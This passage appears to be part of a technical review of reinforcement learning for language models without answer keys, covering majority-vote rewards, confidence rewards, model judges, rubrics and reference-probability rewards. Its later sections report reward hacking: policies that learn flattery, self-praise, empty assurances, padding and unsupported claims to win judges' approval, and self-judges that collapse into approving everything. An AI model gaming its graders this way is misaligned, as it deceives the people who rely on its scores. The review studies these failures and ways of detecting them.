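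That improvement can't have come from learning right answers to the 32 problems. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model's responses to them and little else, which would explain why it does no harm elsewhere, but not why the model got better at other problems.

They also propose using the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true answers. They ran seven models until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, which took between 14 and 195 steps with settings chosen to speed up the process. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training. The researchers say this test needs no answer key, but they need true answers to measure the collapse, because they count a reward as correct only if it matches the one that the true answer would have given. Anyone who wants to stop a run before it collapses would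 also need some labelled problems, or would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the length of the answers.

### How a wrong vote can give mostly correct rewards

When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the majority answer was wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly received a reward of 0.

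Suppose a model makes twelve attempts at the restaurant problem. Two end in 96, one ends in the right answer, 108, and the other nine end in different wrong totals. The vote picks 96 as the label. The two answers of 96 wrongly get a reward of 1 and the answer of 108 wrongly gets 0, but the other nine correctly get 0. On AIME 2024, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's attempts on average, so wrong labels matched few attempts.

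The 92% figure is only slightly higher than what a grader would achieve by rejecting every answer. The model got about 13% of its attempts right, so such a grader would give about 87% correct rewards and teach the model nothing. The errors also fall on the answers that most affect the update. In the restaurant example, GRPO gives each wrong answer of 96 an advantage of +2.24 and the correct answer of 108 an advantage of −0.45. Three quarters of the rewards are correct, but the update still pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Scattered mistakes therefore can't fully explain why majority voting works.

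### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that researchers should look at the whole batch of problems. A training step adds up the parameter changes computed from each problem in the batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the contributions of the other problems can outweigh it.

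Wrong labels do serious damage only if they push the parameters in a common direction. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the total update with true answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the total with majority votes. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\eta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E$$

The number $\eta$ is the share of the true update that the votes fail to deliver, which mostly just slows training. $E$ is the part of the update at right angles to the true one, so it changes what the model learns. Its size relative to the true update, $R$, follows from

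$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

where $B$ is the number of problems and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority answer. The typical size of one problem's contribution is $s_e$ for the errors and $s_g$ for the true updates. The average alignment between different problems, measured by the cosine of the angle between their contributions, is $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the true updates.

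Here is $R$ when half the labels are wrong, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are equal, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02:

| Problems in the batch | Errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors are as aligned as true updates ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Errors without a common direction partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of problems. The true updates have a small part in common, and its total grows in proportion to the number of problems, so it eventually exceeds the total error. If the errors also have a part in common, even a very large batch won't remove it.

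Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities for Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training. The average alignment of the true updates was 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The alignment of the errors was at most 0.0004, about what random rewards produce.

They also compared the directions of vote-based updates and updates based on true answers in five models from the Qwen and Llama families. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they use different problems. The cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across the models, and the cosines between vote updates and true updates were similar. After a correction for the choice of problems, the estimated cosine between vote and true updates was between 1.00 and 1.01 for every model, where values slightly above 1 can result from sampling error. Within the precision of these measurements,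 votes and true answers pushed the models in the same direction.

In a further test, the pattern of errors again mattered more than their number. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1. When they instead flipped 20% based on answer length, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, it fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was negative, so the update pointed away from the true one.

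Self-certainty did worse than majority voting on this measure, with a cosine of 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. It favours confident-looking answers on every problem, so its errors have something in common. This may be one reason self-certainty collapsed in every setting Rahman and colleagues tried, while majority voting sometimes did not.

The batch argument can also explain how a model becomes more accurate than its own majority votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority voting and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, which it had not trained on. Before training, the majority answer was wrong for 66 of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right for 13 of those 66, nearly three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could not have done this, so the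 model must have learned something from other problems that helped with these.

### How far the two accounts agree

Vote and true updates agree at individual steps, but small differences can add up over a run. With true answers, the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 84.5% in 20 steps. With majority-vote rewards, it reached only 77.2%. Single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 26 points with true answers and 24 with majority-vote rewards. The vote-trained model therefore gained mostly in consistency, as the sharpening account predicts. Errors from different steps were also slightly aligned, so they accumulated somewhat faster than they would have by chance.

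The main comparison leaves out problems on which all attempts were right or all were wrong, because true answers produce no update there, although votes still do. When Wilson and colleagues included those problems, the average direction hardly changed, but $R$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. They studied only mathematics, and they did not test their expectation that majority voting will fail where a model has the same misconception about many questions. A model that misunderstands a legal doctrine, for example, could give the same kind of wrong answer to every question that involves it, and those errors wouldn't cancel out.

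The sharpening formula describes training on a single problem whose majority answer stays fixed. It fits the single-problem runs of He and colleagues well, since nothing else in the batch could correct a wrong label. Even in those runs, though, training on a problem whose favoured answer was usually wrong could help the model solve two other problems it had previously failed. In a large and varied batch, other problems can change a wrong majority answer into a right one, so the formula's assumption of a fixed majority may not hold.

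The two studies also cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps without repeating any problems. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps and several passes through the same problems. Both studies can be right if the errors are unrelated at first and later tend in the same direction.

The model that answered 0 to everything suggests how this might happen. When a model can't solve a problem, its answers are scattered, so two or three zeros among 16 attempts may be enough to win the vote. Each win makes 0 more likely on other problems too, so errors on different problems reinforce the same answer. Neither study traced a collapse to this cause, but it would explain why early measurements look so good and later results are so bad.

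Training on small sets was stable, although Wilson and colleagues warn that errors build up when the same problems are repeated. This is probably because learning on a small set soon stops. Once all attempts at a problem give the same answer, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. In the run with 32 problems, the vote reward quickly approached its maximum and the model changed little after that. A large set still contains problems on which the attempts disagree, so the model keeps changing.

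### Buying a few true answers

If wrong labels cause the collapse, correcting some of them might prevent it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed the cause by showing that training stayed stable when they removed every problem whose majority answer was wrong. Identifying those problems required the true answer to every problem, so they then looked for a method that needed true answers to only 20% of the problems.

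Choosing the 20% at random and using majority votes for the rest did not prevent collapse. Nor did choosing the problems on which the model's answers varied most. Some corrections matter much more than others, and the researchers measure this with the corrective advantage gap:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \hat A_i)^2}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ according to the true answer, and $\hat A_i$ its advantage according to the vote. Suppose two of eight attempts at the restaurant problem end in 108, three end in 96, and the other three all differ. The vote picks 96 and the gap is 4.8. If none of the eight attempts had been right, the gap would have been 2.8, because a true label could only have cancelled the bad update without reinforcing anything. If the vote had been right, the gap would have been zero. The most useful answers to buy are therefore usually for problems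 that the model sometimes solves but gets wrong more consistently.

Computing the gap requires the true answer. The researchers' method, CARE, therefore trains two small networks on the true answers obtained so far. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, using signals such as answer length and how the answers are distributed. The other estimates the gap for problems where the majority looks unreliable. CARE trains on the majority answers that look most reliable, obtains true answers where the estimated gap is largest, and drops the remaining problems.

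This table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model:

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

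CARE recovered most of the advantage of a full answer key for the smallest and largest models, and a little over half of it for the middle one. With true answers to 40% of the problems, the smallest model matched full supervision. Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding bad votes. Training on only the randomly chosen true answers worked better than adding votes for the other problems.

Providing answers to a fifth of the questions takes much less work than providing them all, but CARE still needs questions with definite answers that someone can supply.

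### Confidence rewards for programming

Voting is harder to apply to programs because two correct programs may share almost no lines. One could compare their outputs on the same inputs, but this requires suitable inputs and a safe place to run the code, which is much of the work of setting up tests. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested four confidence rewards, including self-certainty, and compared them with GRPO using ordinary software tests. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems.

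The confidence rewards looked competitive at first. The best of them reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, while training with tests reached 15.4% after 100. But scores for all four then levelled off or declined, and the score for self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. Shorter answers received higher rewards, so the model's average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer and lost much of the reasoning needed for hard problems. With tests, answers still averaged about 5,300 tokens.

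Zhao and colleagues had seen the opposite effect on length. Rewarding self-certainty led Qwen2.5-3B to write longer answers and better code. That model had not yet learned to reason at length, whereas the one Jin and colleagues used had. Zhao and colleagues also trained on programming for only 50 steps, so their run may have ended before any decline.

Jin and colleagues tested whether a short period of confidence training helps prepare a model for training with real tests. They switched to tests at various points in the self-certainty run and found no significant advantage over using tests from the start. They recommend working to obtain checkable rewards where possible, and otherwise using confidence rewards only early in training.

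## What happens when a model grades open-ended answers?

Majority voting requires answers that match, and confidence rewards don't depend on what an answer means. Developers therefore usually have a language model read and grade open-ended answers, such as stories or medical advice. Training on these grades can produce writing that people prefer, but it can also make answers longer, more repetitive or less accurate while the grades keep rising.

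In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model judge its own answers. In each round, the model scored several answers one at a time, and the researchers used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

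A year earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had studied the effects of training a model heavily to maximize a learned reward. They derived scaling laws that, according to Motwani and colleagues, show the learned reward rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. Later work found a similar decline with DPO once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

Detecting over-optimization requires a measure of quality other than the training judge's score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common approach. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers, and the difference between their scores shows how far the training judge overrates the policy. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so a small difference doesn't prove that the answers are good.

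### Choosing a judge

A judge can score each answer separately or compare answers in pairs. With separate scores, GRPO learns nothing from eight stories that all get 8 out of 10. Pairwise comparison still ranks them. If there are $G$ answers, the reward for answer $i$ is the share of the others that it beats:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} y_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, and 0 otherwise. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the policy cannot raise it by making the judge more generous to everything. The judge also doesn't need a consistent scale, because only the order of the answers matters.

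But pairwise comparison rewards the answer the judge prefers even when every answer is wrong. If a model invents eight different names for a village schoolteacher, the name the judge finds most plausible still earns a high reward, whereas a judge that scored each name separately could reject all eight. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

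Another choice is between one overall verdict and a list of criteria. Dash and colleagues imagine a request with three requirements: the response must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of them gets 2/3 from a checklist but fails an overall test. They measured the accuracy of both kinds of verdict on instructions that a program could check. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, it accepted 47.7% of the right ones and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones, so $J$ was only 0.14. When it judged one requirement at a time, $J$ was 0.59.

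A checklist also averages out some of the judge's mistakes. If the errors on $K$ requirements are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. A longer list won't help if the judge tends to make the same mistake on every item. Partial credit also rewards incomplete responses.

Motwani and colleagues calculate that when two answers are closely matched, an overall verdict contains $\alpha^2$ times as much information about a criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone, where $\alpha$ is the criterion's weight in the judge's overall preference. With 13 equally important criteria, $\alpha$ is 1/13, so it would take 169 overall verdicts to learn as much about originality as from one verdict on originality. Even this number assumes that the answers' differences on the other 12 criteria are known.

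The judge can stay frozen or change along with the policy, and it can be the same model as the policy or a stronger one. Some developers also train judges on tasks with known answers. Dash and colleagues compared three frozen judges that used the same checklists. They tested the policy on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. The policy scored 73.9% before training and 73.8% after 200 steps with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. It reached 82.4% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B.

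### Scoring medical advice with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training question its own rubric. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake, which they call pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9.

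One of their questions concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. Suppose one answer calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Another recommends 150 and warns against a rapid correction, but shows no calculation:

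| Criterion, shortened | Weight | "Give 780 mEq" | "Give about 150 mEq" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
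| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | No |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The safer answer scores higher, but the answer that recommends about five times the intended dose still gets a third of the available reward. The result also depends on careful judging, because the fourth criterion has two parts and the dangerous answer meets only one. If the judge gives credit for the criterion anyway, that answer scores 0.45, almost as much as the safer one.

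Language models wrote most of these rubrics. For about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o received the question and a reference answer and produced the criteria, and o3-mini did the same for a similar number of science questions. The reference answers stood in for expert guidance. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training Qwen2.5-7B with different information for the judge, which gave each answer one score from 1 to 10. They evaluated the results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

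| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model can write useful grading criteria if it has a good answer to work from. A rubric written without one was hardly better than giving the judge a reference answer.

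GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. The policy's improvement on GPQA is more reliable evidence because GPQA's multiple-choice science questions have definite answers. Rubric training beat training on overall scores given without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA and up to 31% on HealthBench.

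Experts can also supply the criteria more directly. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that a judge using the criteria agreed with expert grades they had set aside. They then combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. The combined reward varied within 44% of the groups of rewrites that GRPO compares, versus 6.5% for a simple hit-or-miss reward, so GRPO could learn from far more groups.

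### What a rubric leaves out

An answer to the bicarbonate question could meet all seven criteria and then add a false claim about another drug. It would still score 1 because no criterion covers that drug, and nobody can write criteria for every false statement an answer might contain.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from mistakes by the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had three leading models use the same rubrics to check the criteria for which the model being trained had newly received credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

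In medicine, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion or that seemed to imply the required point but never stated it.

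Better judging did not solve the other problem. When the three models applied the rubrics, they preferred the policy trained with the strong medical judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
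| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Criteria that can be met by including something accounted for 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. The policy met more of them as it wrote longer answers with more factual claims, but it also made more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that the missing penalties caused the decline. The evaluators were also models and might have favored short answers too much. Even so, the results are good evidence that a higher rubric score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

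Adding more pitfall criteria may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues found in one test that removing all of them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, and so write pitfall criteria that are too vague to catch much.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when a policy has stopped improving, without asking another judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable it finds the same answers without the rubric:

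$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is usually negative and rises towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted to. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising. But the panel used the same rubrics, so $\Delta$ would not reveal omissions in the rubrics.

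### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues first found that a model could pick out the better stories among its own, then used this ability to train it. They designed their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, to keep the model from over-optimizing a fixed rubric. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model (Qwen3-4B in the main experiments) and compares stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time. It needs no human ratings or stronger model.

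For the first 100 steps, the only criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. Plot coherence joins at step 100 and character depth at step 200, and the list continues through tension, dialogue and other qualities until originality, the thirteenth, joins at step 1,200. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With $k$ criteria, the reward for story $i$ is

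$$R_i = \frac{1}{2}W_i^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1}W_i^{(m)}$$

where $W_i^{(m)}$ is the share of the other stories that it beats on criterion $m$.

At step 250 there are three criteria and eight stories for each prompt. Suppose one story beats six of the other seven on character depth, three on following the prompt and four on plot. Its reward is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{7} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{7} \approx 0.68$$

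The average is 0.5, so its advantage is +0.18. (This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.) By the last hundred steps, each of the 12 older criteria has a weight of only about 4%.

The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained each model on a single criterion. The models' stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

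For comparison, they trained the same model with the whole rubric from the start and a separate score for each story. The reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the win rate against the original model fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray symbols or foreign words. One story opened with a reporter who had covered small-town oddities, but it had a string of punctuation marks where the length of time should have been.

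The researchers also tested the two changes separately. This table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to the original model's on FictionBench, a writing benchmark:

| | Whole rubric from the start | One criterion added at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparison | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain on this benchmark came from comparing stories in pairs. Gradually adding criteria helped only when combined with pairwise comparison, though it also kept the model's writing more varied. The order of the criteria does not seem to matter much. With three random orders, the win rates were 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%.

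In a blind test, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Their judgments are much stronger evidence than another model's grades, and there was no significant sign that they preferred stories for their length. But they compared the trained model only with the original model, so the claim that the new method beats a static rubric depends on model judges.

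The researchers then applied the method to health advice, with 13 general criteria and a new one every 50 steps. The gains over the original model on HealthBench were as follows. The last column covers a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed:

| Training method | All of HealthBench | Confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| A separate rubric for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
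| Criteria added gradually, separate scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparison | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Here most of the improvement came from the gradual schedule, and pairwise comparison added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment, are definite enough for a judge to score directly.

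However, the researchers drew their 13 criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so training resembled the test. Mahmoud and colleagues had also found that a policy's HealthBench scores rose even though judges without rubrics preferred the original model's answers. The gains therefore show that the answers contain more of what physicians asked for, but not that they are more accurate overall.

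### Appeal and truth

A win rate over the original model measures how much the model has improved, so a 4-billion-parameter model can have a high win rate and still write weak stories. On FictionBench, Qwen3-4B beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 12.1% of comparisons before training and 40.0% after, but the larger model still usually won.

The size of the measured improvement also depends on the judge and on whether it compares stories or scores them separately. On a different writing benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons, but when it scored stories separately, the average fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0. The other two judges gave the trained model both more wins and higher scores.

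Human readers' preferences are close to the real goal in fiction, where appeal is much of what a writer wants, but rewarding appeal can make a model less accurate on factual questions. Suppose a model is asked for the name of a village schoolteacher in 1790. One answer gives the name Webb and a convincing, detailed account of his life, while another states that the name is unknown. A reader without the parish register may well prefer the first. A frozen copy of the policy can't check the name either, and telling it to judge "factual correctness" doesn't give it the missing fact.

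In the rubric experiments, too, a policy can win 85.8% of comparisons under a rubric while its factual correctness declines. Judges can also be fooled without a rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies were trained against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. The policies learned to fool both those judges and the stronger judge used for evaluation, and one reached an 89.6% win rate in creative writing on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. A very high win rate can therefore be a sign of reward hacking, especially when all the judges are models.

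*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length among the common tricks in this kind of training. They work because the judge rewards answers that don't deserve it. Models can exploit such false positives in mathematics too, but here no answer key exposes them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave judges eight biases. Models trained with these judges began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An auditing model that did not know about the biases flagged all six hacked runs. Automatic audits can therefore catch some tricks, but a false date in an otherwise ordinary answer would be much harder to notice than repeated self-praise.

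### When the judge is also being trained

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge changed from one round to the next, but most of the later experiments above used a frozen judge. Soft-SVeRL, the self-judging method of Dash and colleagues, uses the current policy as the judge, so every training step can change the judge's standards. Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The judge had come to approve nearly everything, so bad responses received high rewards. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse".

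The method includes three safeguards. The judge votes several times on each requirement, which makes its verdicts less random. The model also practises judging, both on examples with known correct verdicts and on its own recent responses, using its votes as the labels. Finally, a penalty discourages approving votes on responses that failed at least one requirement.

With all of these safeguards and eight votes per requirement, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain that is much smaller than the gains with a stronger outside judge. The stabilized runs were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would work indefinitely. The method also depends on examples with known verdicts, which are easy to produce for IFEval because a program can check the requirements.

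In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also had one model alternate between writing answers and judging them, but without any outside reward. The model is rewarded for writing answers that beat its other answers in pairwise comparisons, and for giving verdicts that are consistent with one another. This raised Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, from 52.4% to 59.9%. The consistency reward can make a judge less erratic, but it doesn't ensure good verdicts, because a judge that always preferred the more flattering answer would be perfectly consistent. The win rate again measures preference, so it doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate.

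Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested self-judging on grade-school mathematics, where they could compare every verdict with the truth. After each solution, they asked the model being trained "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability it gave "Yes" as the reward. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 30% accuracy to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when trained on the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge made little difference.

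When training continued well past this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions contained many empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. Adding three frozen models from other families as judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned to produce phrases that most of the judges accepted.

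Giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with answers to 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. This is surprising because in the majority-vote experiments by Wang, Lu and colleagues, correct answers to a random 20% of problems did not prevent collapse.

The logarithm may be part of the reason. Suppose a reassuring phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99, which increases the reward by about 0.1. If the judge has access to the true answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, which lowers the reward by about 9. One such loss roughly cancels the gains from the same phrase on 99 other problems. The training method doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the large penalty keeps its full size.

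If this explanation is right, a small number of expert answers could also discourage general tricks in open-ended work, where the same flattering phrases succeed on many prompts. But comparing a legal memo with an expert's is harder than telling 96 from 108, because the judge has to decide whether a memo that reaches a different conclusion is wrong or a reasonable alternative.

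## Can a reward be built without a checker or a judge?

Some training methods try to avoid using a judge to grade answers. They reward a model for reasoning that makes an existing good answer more probable, for success in a game with a recorded solution, or for forecasts that come true. They all still need information from outside the model, but this information is often easier to collect than expert grades.

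### Reasoning that makes a good answer more probable

Suppose someone has written a good answer to a question. The model hasn't seen it, but a trainer can measure how probable the model finds it after the model's own reasoning. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, turn this probability into a reward. The policy writes some reasoning and an answer. The trainer then replaces the answer with the reference answer and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each of its tokens:

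$$r = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n} - b\right)$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, and $b$ is the same average when the policy writes no reasoning. Subtracting $b$ removes the reward for an answer that was easy to guess from the question alone.

The formula averages the probabilities because a product depends too much on single tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large. The average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

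Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the policy's answer instead of its reasoning. They consider all the reasoning that might have led to that answer, and ask how probable the reference answer would be after it. With $M$ samples of reasoning, $s_1$ to $s_M$, the estimated reward for answer $a$ with reference $a^*$ is

$$\rho(a, a^*) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)}$$

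This is an average of the reference answer's probability, in which reasoning counts for more if it is likely to produce $a$.

Take two attempts at the restaurant bill, with 108 as the reference answer. One attempt includes the appetizer and the other forgets it. Suppose that "108" is a single token and has a probability of 0.10 without any reasoning:

| | Includes the appetizer, answers 108 | Forgets the appetizer, answers 96 |
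|---|---|---|
| Probability of "108" after the reasoning | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "96" after the reasoning | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| RLPR reward | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional expectation reward | 0.88 | 0.04 |

Both methods favour the right attempt, but they would treat a wrong final answer after correct reasoning differently. If the policy included the appetizer and then wrote 96 by chance, RLPR would still give a reward of 0.80, because it scores the reasoning and reinforces the whole response. The conditional expectation reward for 96 would be 0.04.

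Both rewards can also give partial credit. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the question is how many multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The right answer, 14, earned 0.752, while 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing. The formula contains only probabilities, so an answer earns credit if the reasoning behind it could also have led to the reference answer, whether or not the two are close in meaning. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the credit for 13 to its closeness to 14. They also prove that the reward's average over all the policy's answers equals the probability of an exact match, so partial credit changes how the reward is distributed among answers but not its average.

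Yu, Ji and colleagues used a method called RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. Training with a rule-based checker raised accuracy to 52.6%, and a model trained with a specially built verifier scored 52.0%. These differences are small, but RLPR needed neither a checker nor a verifier. The benchmarks mostly have short, definite answers, so the results don't show whether RLPR would work for writing a legal memo.

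### Long answers and proofs

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, designed a related method, JEPO, for data such as written proofs. They want to raise the total probability that the model will arrive at the reference answer by any line of reasoning. Nobody can add up all the possible lines of reasoning, so they maximize a lower bound instead:

$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

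where $x$ is the question and $c$ is a line of reasoning drawn from the policy. The right side is the average log-probability of the reference answer. In the restaurant example, the two logarithms are −0.11 and −3.91, with an average of −2.01. The average probability is 0.46, and its logarithm is −0.78. The bound is far too low here because a single failed attempt drags down the average of the logarithms. Tang and colleagues therefore average the probabilities of several attempts first and then take the logarithm. This brings the bound closer to the target as the number of attempts grows, and it worked better in their experiments.

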